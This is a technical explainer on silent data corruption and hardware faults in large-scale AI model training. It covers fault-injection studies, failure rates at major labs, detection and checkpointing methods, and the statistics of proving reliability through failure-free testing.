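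A later test suggests that other parts of the computer need protection too. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes an unprotected chip that classified images under a proton beam. The system sometimes stopped working and sometimes gave wrong outputs without warning. The test used a narrow beam centred on the processor and a wide beam that also hit the memory and other electronics on the board. All nine episodes began under the wide beam.

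*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) therefore recommends several layers of protection, including ECC, repeated critical calculations and checks on outputs. It also recommends scrubbing, which means regularly reading the memory and repairing single flipped bits before a second bit flips in the same block. The satellite could scrub more often in parts of its orbit with more radiation.

Google estimates that a chip producing one answer per second would give about one wrong result per three million answers, and considers this probably acceptable. Training is harder because many chips work on the same model. At Google's rates, a group of 1,000 chips would make about one silent error an hour. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open what those errors would do to the model.

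## What does a wrong value do to a model while it is being trained?

During training, a wrong value can change the model's weights, and every later step then starts from the changed weights. When a trained model is in use, a wrong value can spoil one answer, or many if it is in a stored weight, but reloading the weights removes it.

### How one wrong gradient reaches every machine

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and the program measures their error with a number called the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimizer then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

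A model with a single weight w = 2 that predicts w × x gives 6 for x = 3. If the correct answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.01, the weight becomes 2.18 and the loss falls to about 6.

Large models train on many GPUs at once. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different examples, average their gradients and all apply the same update. Suppose four copies compute gradients of −18, −16, −20 and −18, so the average is −18. If a flipped exponent bit changes the first gradient to −4,608, the average becomes about −1,166, and all four copies move the weight from 2 to about 13.7. The copies still match exactly, so comparing them would not reveal the error. A comparison would reveal only a mistake made after the averaging, when one GPU calculates the update wrongly.

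Two standard parts of a training program limit the damage. Gradient clipping shrinks all the gradients by the same factor if their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds a limit, often 1. The update is then small, but it mostly follows the faulty value. The other part is the optimizer. AdamW, a common one, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient g and of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

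v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Apart from two smaller terms, the Adam optimizer moves a weight by the learning rate times m/√v, where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of the gradient's square. A very large gradient raises both m and √v, so with the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, it moves the weight by only 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. But v takes much longer than m to return to normal. After a gradient 1,000 times the usual size, √v is about 32 times too large, and the weight changes correspondingly slowly until v recovers about 7,000 steps later.

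### Training on real faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they gave wrong results without reporting an error. Some had passed these tests at first and failed only after being used in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy machines produced identical results down to the last bit, and any difference came from the faulty hardware.

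The first test replaced each faulty machine's results with a healthy machine's after every block of the network, so that errors could not accumulate. Twelve of the 15 machines produced wrong values. The worst produced 2.9% wrong values in one part of the forward pass, while another produced fewer than one in 100 trillion. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large, and the errors often came in bursts. The second test let errors accumulate within a training step and corrected only the weights at the end of it. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their true size.

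They then left the errors uncorrected and trained a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps. The loss was almost the same as on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted away from those trained on healthy hardware, at similar rates on most machines whether errors were common or rare. Ma and colleagues infer that an error merely pushes training onto a different path, and that the model's loss surface determines how quickly the paths separate. A harmless rounding difference would probably have had the same effect, so drifting weights alone are not evidence of a worse model.

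The harm was clearer in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular task. Most models that the team fine-tuned on faulty machines scored about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training examples had been in a different order. But on one machine, the loss jumped shortly before the end of a task, and the resulting model got every test question wrong. On two other machines, the loss jumped in the middle of the same task, and training had time to recover.

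Three of the four researchers later trained smaller models on 12 faulty machines. With a low learning rate, the worst final loss was 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. With a rate ten times higher, it was more than 0.5% higher on five machines, and training broke down on one machine. The higher rate had produced the better model on healthy hardware, so developers may have to choose between the best settings and the most fault-tolerant ones. The early steps were the most sensitive. When training at the high rate continued from a healthy checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) at step 2,000, the largest gap was 0.05%. One machine made no errors with the standard model but produced "not a number" values with a wider one, so a test with a small model may not trigger a fault.

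### Injected faults in the forward and backward pass

Faulty machines are rare, and researchers cannot choose where the errors occur, so *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) injected faults deliberately. It flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions on a single GPU while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only flipping exponent bits measurably affected the loss. Faults in the forward pass caused brief spikes at most, but faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

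In some runs the gradient norm became infinite. Clipping then multiplied every gradient by 1/∞ = 0, so the optimizer continued in its previous direction, using only m, the running average of past gradients. In a data-parallel run, that step would also lose the work of all the other GPUs.

The damage depended heavily on how often the faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step in 1,000. It was 4.33 with a fault in one step in 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

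Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector that repeats a training step when the size of the weight updates suddenly jumps. In runs of 10,000 steps with about 100 faults, models trained without the detector ended 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind the fault-free runs, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Models trained with it ended level with the fault-free runs, and training took about 1% longer.

A broken circuit can corrupt many values at once in a regular pattern, which flipping a single bit does not reproduce. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) therefore used the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU to simulate permanent faults, and recorded the patterns of wrong values that got past its protections. They replayed these patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. They measured model quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The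 fault-free result was a perplexity of 28.5, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28.5 equally likely tokens.

The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model, with 124 million weights. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | No usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
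| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because its runs that didn't crash stayed closest to normal, although it had the most crashes. FP16 had fewer crashes but produced more models that were worse without any obvious sign. When a fault occurred at every step, the median FP16 run still reached a normal perplexity of 28.6, but the worst 5% ended above 192. Faults in 1% of steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity in any format.

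Altenbernd and colleagues found the backward pass far more sensitive to faults than the forward pass, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found the forward pass very fragile. The backward pass calculates both the gradients passed between layers and the weight gradients used for the update. In the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, faults in forward outputs or passed-back gradients led to crash rates of about 60%, while faults in weight gradients did little harm. This may be because a wrong weight gradient affects only one layer's update, while the other errors spread through many layers. That seems more likely than their suggestion that averaging over 16 GPUs dilutes a wrong weight gradient, because a forward error reaches the other GPUs through the same averages, and dividing by 16 makes little difference to a value that is 10³⁸ times too large. The backward pass that Altenbernd and colleagues tested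 contained both kinds of gradient, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

### Why some attention faults go unnoticed

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how identical faults affect the different parts of a transformer layer. The attention part computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It multiplies the current token's query by each token's key to get a score s for each token. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities (temperature scaling with T = 1). The output is the weighted average of the values. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 3 and 2 (single numbers, for simplicity).

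| Case | Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Wrong key for the third token | 2, 1, 10,000 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Second value changed from 3 to 768 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 189 |

A wrong key makes the network attend to the wrong token, but the output is still of ordinary size because even an absurd score can't push it above the largest value. The residual connection then adds this output to the layer's input, which makes the error even harder to notice. A wrong value vector doesn't pass through softmax, so its error remains obvious.

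Xia and colleagues injected faults into two models with 124 and 135 million weights. They flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in 1% of the training steps. Faults in the value vectors or in the feed-forward part of the layer caused the largest jumps in the loss, but these faded during later steps. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the wrong attention continuing to influence the weight updates. The location of the fault mattered much less in the backward pass.

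"Lasting" damage here means damage still present at the end of a run of fewer than 1,000 steps. Xia and colleagues also compared it with the variation between fault-free runs, whose final losses differed by at most 0.0005. A fault can change the loss by much more than that and still barely affect the finished model.

### Three protections in TrainSDC

Xia and colleagues' method, also called TrainSDC, protects each part of the step differently:

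1. It computes all the queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results. Any difference raises an alarm.
2. It measures the residual gain, the change in the typical size of the numbers across a residual connection. All GPUs hold the same weights, so each GPU's gain should be close to the median of the others. A large deviation raises an alarm.
3. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 32,768 times larger, and divides the gradients by the same number before the update.

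After an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step.

The third protection works because flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks it. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has a 0 in bit 4 of its exponent, and flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and the same bit is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536. A gradient that is far too small does little harm, because it adds almost nothing to the average. But the top exponent bit is still 0 after scaling, because the number is still below 2, so flipping that bit remains disastrous.

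For the main test, Xia and colleagues trained two larger models on six GPUs and injected 813 faults within 814 steps. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers. They also tested their own implementation of the detector by Altenbernd and colleagues.

| Model and protection | Extra time per step | Rise in perplexity, 10 numbers | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, none | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
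| Llama 3.2-1B, Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, TrainSDC | 1.65% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 0% | 5.43 | Training failed |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Altenbernd and colleagues | 11.2% | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, TrainSDC | 6.76% | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Both models were at a very early stage of training, after about 100 million tokens of text. The smaller faults raised the models' final loss by only about 0.02, or roughly 2% in perplexity. The extra time is for steps without faults, so it excludes the time spent repeating a step after an alarm.

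Rescaling prevented most of the harm from the smaller faults. On its own, it reduced Llama's rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07, whereas the check on queries and keys alone reduced it only to 4.00. Faults in queries and keys therefore caused little of the total harm in this test. No single protection was enough against the larger faults. With rescaling alone, the run produced infinite values, perhaps because of flips in the top exponent bit.

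The checks caught every fault in the queries and keys, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. Overall, they detected 42% of the smaller forward faults and 82% of the larger ones. They most often missed faults in the attention scores and weights, which come after the queries and keys, so the double calculation doesn't cover them.

### Running the whole calculation twice

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the more thorough approach of running every operation twice and comparing the results. It limits the slowdown in two ways. To save memory, large training runs often delete intermediate results after the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass, and SpareTrain uses this recomputation as the second run. It also postpones other duplicate calculations until the GPU would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from other GPUs.

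On up to 32 GPUs, SpareTrain was 3–14% slower than unprotected training and processed 12–35% more text per second than plain duplication. Park and colleagues tested it on much larger models than the other protection studies used, including Llama-3-70B. SpareTrain has a higher overhead than TrainSDC, though the figures come from different models and hardware. But it can catch a one-off error in any operation, while TrainSDC's alarms missed about a third of the forward faults. That protection seems worth a few percent more computing time on a long and expensive run.

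### When the same chip is wrong again

Most of these protections assume that a repeated calculation will be correct. The experiments by Xia and colleagues and by Altenbernd and colleagues switched off the injected faults when a step was repeated, so the second attempt always succeeded. Real faults often recur on the same device. Ma and colleagues write that silent errors in large training runs usually come from latent defects, which show up only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describes a machine with such a defect, whose wrong arithmetic pushed the gradient norm to about a million in one run. The machine had been used in earlier runs, where the symptoms were subtle because the numbers inside the model were smaller.

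Suppose a defective circuit fails in a fraction p of its calculations and gives the same wrong result each time it fails. If a program runs a calculation twice on that circuit and the failures are independent, the two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p). They are both wrong and match with probability p².

| Failure rate p | Both wrong, no alarm | Results differ, alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
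| 90% | 81% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Running a calculation twice on the same circuit is therefore a good check for rare faults but can't detect a permanent one. Heat or low voltage may also affect both attempts, which makes matching errors more likely than the table suggests. A GPU may happen to send the second calculation to a different circuit, but this isn't guaranteed. Altenbernd and colleagues rely on it when they expect a repeated step to give a different result.

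TrainSDC's residual check compares each GPU with the others, so it can still detect a permanent fault. But repeating the step on the same GPU may give another wrong result. An operator could repeat the step once on that GPU and, if the alarm returns, move the job to a spare machine.

Ma and colleagues suggest running an extra copy of the model on different hardware from the start. At each step, it would repeat the work of one of the other copies and compare the gradients. With 100 copies, this adds about 1% to the hardware and checks each copy once every 100 steps. A fault that corrupts every step would be detected within 100 steps, but one that corrupts 1% of steps would go undetected for about 10,000 steps on average.

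## How often do faulty chips disturb large training runs, and how are they found?

The usual reference point for hardware failures in training is Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, trained on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.78 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update software, and the other 419 came about 3.1 hours apart. Meta attributes about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is about one hardware failure every four hours. Later papers often give the time between hardware failures as 2.78 hours, but that figure includes planned interruptions and those with other causes. Silent data corruption caused six of the unplanned interruptions (1.4%), or one every nine days.

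In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its largest model every week or two. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of its 678 unexpected interruptions (5.5%), and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. This category also includes "not a number" errors, and one bad machine can interrupt a job several times, so the higher share doesn't mean that chips had become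 worse since Llama 3.

*TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. In the table, the figure for 32,000 GPUs is based on an assumed eight GPUs per server, and the figure for 100,000 GPUs is Meta's estimate.

| Number of GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 | *TrainMover* |
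| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 50,000 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |

The number of GPU-hours per interruption varies tenfold between rows, but it would be constant if all GPUs failed independently at the same rate. The number of GPUs alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often a run will stop. The clusters probably differ in age and maintenance, and the sources may count failures differently. Scaling the rate at 32,000 GPUs to 100,000 GPUs would give an interruption every 50 minutes, so Meta's estimate of 18 minutes is rather pessimistic by comparison.

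### Checkpoints and restarts

In most large runs, every GPU has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed GPU stops the whole job. The operator replaces the faulty machine, restarts the whole job from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work repeated after each failure, but each save takes time.

Suppose that saving takes a time C, failures occur every M on average, and the program saves at intervals of T. It spends a fraction C/T of its time on saving. Each failure also destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a fraction T/(2M). The total, C/T + T/(2M), is smallest when

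T = √(2 × C × M)

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, measured how long training stops at each save on more than 16,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A common method stopped it for 13 seconds. Their own method, which copies the data to the memory of other machines in the background, stopped it for 0.02 seconds. The table combines these times with Llama 3's 3.1 hours between unplanned interruptions.

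| Saving time | Interval | Time lost to saving | Time lost to repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 s | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 13 s | 9 minutes (optimal) | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.02 s | 21 seconds (optimal) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single training step can take about 20 seconds, so with the faster method the program may as well save after every step.

Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a run on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, only 8 minutes (44%) remain for training. Meta therefore divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. The returning group copies the current weights from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to the step it missed, so all groups finish that step with the same weights. This reduced the delay from 10 minutes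 to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%.

The formula for T assumes that the operator notices a failure at once. Silent corruption may go unnoticed for thousands of steps, and the latest checkpoints may be corrupted too. Operators therefore need to keep older checkpoints. They also have to find the faulty chip before they restart, or it will corrupt the run again.

### What 23 defective GPUs did wrong

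*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had given wrong results without triggering an alarm. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once errors began, they usually became more frequent. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. Most of these faults therefore probably did not exist when the chips were new, so no test at that stage could have found them.

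Four of the GPUs first made errors in matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues tested them in several number formats, including FP64 (64-bit floating point), TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) and INT8 (8-bit integers).

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | TF32 and INT8 | BF16 and FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
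| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to establish this, but all four would have passed a stress test that multiplied matrices only in BF16. The other 19 GPUs first went wrong in other operations, such as attention, normalisation or the routing of tokens.

When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. If a fault appears with probability p per attempt, a tester needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At one in 100 million, this is 300 million attempts, or more than nine years at one per second. Temperature, clock speed and the error counts from ECC memory looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs, so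 they could not be used to predict the faults.

Two of the cases looked like software bugs. The first occurred in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends tokens to different experts (specialised parts of the network). The program counts the tokens for each expert and separately marks which token goes where. A defective GPU set some of these marks wrongly, so the data no longer matched the counts, and the program stopped at a later line with an error about mismatched sizes. The code on that line was correct, so the engineers who followed the error message looked in the wrong place.

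In the second case, the loss jumped during training. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six runs, but not always at the same step. A software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

It can take days or weeks before anyone suspects a faulty chip, and confirming the suspicion by repeating the training run can take more computing than the original run. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a GPU that errs once in 10,000 steps by repeating runs takes as much computing as training about three complete models. By then, the GPU may have spoiled ten or more checkpoints.

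### Replaying the same work on two groups of machines

Zheng and colleagues built a system called SDCHunter to shorten the search. It works in four steps:

1. After an alarm such as a jump in the loss, it loads a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, each with several copies of the model.
2. It gives both halves the same training data. The program fixes all random choices and the order of every sum, so healthy machines produce results that match to the last bit.
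3. Whenever one part of the model passes its results to the next, SDCHunter computes a short fingerprint of them. It compares the fingerprints from the two halves, removes any group of machines that deviates and restarts the training job without it.
4. It then repeats the faulty step on the removed group and on a healthy one, compares the results layer by layer and finds the first value that differs. The GPU that computed this value is the defective one.

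If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is right, a third group of spare machines repeats the work. The replay covers fewer than 100 training steps and slows them by less than 4%. Training resumes within an hour. Identifying the individual GPU takes up to another hour but no longer delays the job. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance.

ByteDance keeps the arithmetic repeatable during normal training too, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01%. Repeatable answers add far more overhead on servers that run finished models, probably because the number of requests there changes constantly, while a training run can use the same batch size at every step.

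SDCHunter had a 91% success rate with injected faults. It found 100% of the defective GPUs in a test on real cases, but that result is a weaker guide because it is partly circular. The test included only confirmed cases, and SDCHunter had apparently identified many of them in the first place.

ByteDance's earlier method, which Wan and colleagues describe, replays the job twice, dividing the machines into different groups each time. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, the first replay uses six groups of four neighbours, and the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. The second replay groups the machines by their remainder after division by 6, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups. The method is quick if the fault appears in both replays, but a rare fault may appear in neither. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, only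 1.2% of failures required this method. Removing machines that simple health checks had flagged resolved 33%, and restarting the job without other changes resolved 23%.

### Checking calculations during training

SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents caused a visible problem, such as a loss value of "not a number", so a method that starts only after an alarm would probably have missed most of them.

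AEGIS found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The rate fell as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second. On 10,000 GPUs, that is one every six days at first and one every 15 days later. Llama 3's rate, also scaled to 10,000 GPUs, was one every 14 days.

All these rates are lower bounds, because they leave out errors that no check detected. ByteDance used other means to find one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. AEGIS kept its overhead low by running some checks on only a sample of the calculations. Without sampling, the average overhead was 1.6% to 2.4%.

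### The checksum test

One of these checks is the checksum for matrix multiplication, this time with row sums instead of column sums. It relies on the identity

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. With the same matrices as before, A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], the two sides are

(AB)1 = [19 + 22; 43 + 50] = [41; 93]

A(B1) = A[11; 15] = [1 × 11 + 2 × 15; 3 × 11 + 4 × 15] = [41; 93]

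Rounding makes this test unreliable in low-precision formats. BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so storing a result in that range can change it by up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such results, the rounding errors typically add up to about 37. A fault that changes one result by 20 would not stand out from that error. If the developers set the alarm threshold at 20, rounding alone would trigger the alarm on more than half of the rows.

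AEGIS avoids most of this rounding by taking its row sums from FP32 values before the GPU rounds them to BF16. The GPU's matrix units multiply BF16 numbers but add the products in FP32, which has steps of only about 0.00003 in the same range. In a test with injected errors as large as the usual difference between the two FP32 sums, this version detected 98% of the errors, while the BF16 version detected none. The BF16 version matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

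A similar check protects attention. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates the gradients of the value vectors as dV = PᵀdO, where P contains the attention weights and dO the gradients of the attention output. Each row of P adds up to 1, so dV and dO must have the same column sums. For example, if P = [0.7 0.3; 0.4 0.6] and dO = [10; 20], then

dV = [0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 20; 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 20] = [15; 15]

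and both columns add up to 30. An error in the attention weights usually breaks this equality, so the check covers much of the calculation that produced them.

The third kind of check found 12 of the 18 incidents. Training programs often calculate intermediate results twice to save memory, and AEGIS, like SpareTrain, makes use of this repetition. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results, which should match exactly. This covers operations for which AEGIS has no checksum, such as normalisation.

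### From suspicion to confirmation

Even with FP32 sums, a large difference can occur without a fault, so AEGIS checks further before reporting one. It saves the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of the result, and training continues. Later, while the GPU would otherwise wait for data from other machines, AEGIS recalculates that row of the result. It reports a fault only if the new result differs from the saved one in at least one bit. Rounding can't cause a false alarm at this stage, because both calculations round in the same way.

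The threshold for suspicion also adjusts automatically. It can double after an alarm and halve again after a quiet period, so that a noisy phase of training doesn't produce more suspicions than the GPU has time to check. Google's replays for *Gemini 2.5* work in a similar way. About 94% of the suspicions were unfounded, but repeating 0.25% of the steps takes little computing time.

Like other checks that repeat a calculation on the same GPU, this one misses errors that are identical each time. Lei and colleagues observed that none of their incidents occurred every time the GPU repeated the same work, but this may partly reflect which faults AEGIS can confirm. Errors that occur every time are also the easiest to find with an ordinary test.

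AEGIS separately issues a warning when one GPU's checksum difference is far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same work, for instance a million times larger. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs that later proved faulty. Six came from one GPU whose errors nobody could reproduce offline, and three came early in training, when unusual values are common.

### Do offline tests find 30% or 70% of bad GPUs?

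Companies also test GPUs offline, by running standard calculations while no training job is using the machine. The two ByteDance papers seem to disagree about how well this works. Zheng and colleagues report that the manufacturer's diagnostic tool found 30% of the defective GPUs, GPU-Burn, a common stress test, found 20%, and the best offline method found 37.5%. Lei and colleagues write that offline diagnostics find about 70%, citing Wan and colleagues. But in their own experiment, the manufacturer's tests found only two of eight machines with known faults (25%).

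Lei and colleagues explain the gap by earlier screening. All eight GPUs had passed strict offline tests before joining the training cluster, so the faults that such tests easily find were already gone. If a first test finds 70 of 100 defective GPUs, the other 30 enter service, and the same test may find only a quarter of those when they later cause trouble. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPUs from production clusters, which would explain their low figures. A success rate of 70% may therefore be realistic for a first screening, and 20% to 40% for GPUs already in service.

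A faulty GPU can also pass a test and fail again later. Lei and colleagues restarted one GPU with a known memory fault, and it then passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later. On another faulty GPU, they trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run gave a different loss, so a single test run would have had a 98% chance of missing the fault. Offline tests are still worth running because they catch the worst chips before they do damage, but they can't replace checks during training.

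### Chips that become slow instead of wrong

Some faulty machines give correct results but take too long. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, call them grey nodes and found many causes in Amazon's training clusters, including heat. When a GPU's temperature rose from 50°C to 77°C, its clock slowed from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz to protect the chip. If a training step consisted only of calculation, this GPU would take 40% longer to finish it, and all the others would have to wait. In a job on 10,000 GPUs, one hot GPU would then waste as much computing power as losing more than 2,800 GPUs. A GPU that stops completely may do less harm, because the operator notices and replaces it.

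Software can hide such faults. When a GPU's network adapter fails, the communication software may send that GPU's data through another GPU's adapter. The job continues without an alarm, but two GPUs now share one connection. In one of Amazon's jobs, repairing such a fault reduced the time per step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds.

A slow machine is hard to find because all the others slow down with it. Salpekar and colleagues measure how long each GPU spends in the communication step that all GPUs join at the end of a stage of work. Healthy GPUs reach this step early and wait, while the slow one arrives last and hardly waits, so the GPU with the shortest communication time is most likely the slow one.

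Liu and colleagues' system, Guard, monitors the time per step along with temperatures, clock speeds and network traffic. It also tests machines under realistic workloads before they join a job. It reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%. Diagnostic tools can also cause slowdowns. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to NVIDIA's diagnostic program, which had removed a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed fixed.

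## How much testing does a claim of robustness need?

A GPU that makes one error in 100 million calculations will pass almost any test, and so will a model that makes one dangerous mistake in 100 million uses. A test without failures can therefore only set an upper limit on how often a system fails, not prove that the system is safe. That limit falls as the test gets longer.

### The rule of three

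If a system fails on each use with probability p, and the uses are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit at 95% confidence, we look for the p that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above about 3%.

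Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million uses takes 3 million uses with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. A system is likely to pass the 3-million-use test only if it is much better than the target. A system whose failure rate is exactly one in a million would pass only 5% of the time, and one with a tenth of that failure rate would still not pass about a quarter of the time.

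The uses must also be independent of each other and typical of real operating conditions. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3 million in 28 hours, but if it rains throughout, those images are weak evidence of how the system performs on sunny days.

For aircraft, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), regulators require that no such failure be expected over the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which together make up to a billion flights.

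| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| At most 1 failure in a million uses | 3 million uses |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 342 years with 1,000 copies |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. If it receives one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a single copy would take 1.3 years on average to fail. Faster testing helps little for a flight controller or a self-driving car, which processes many inputs every second.

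Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system will keep working after it has run for a time t₀ without a failure. For an observer who knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the system can expect more, but most of that confidence then comes from the belief rather than the test.

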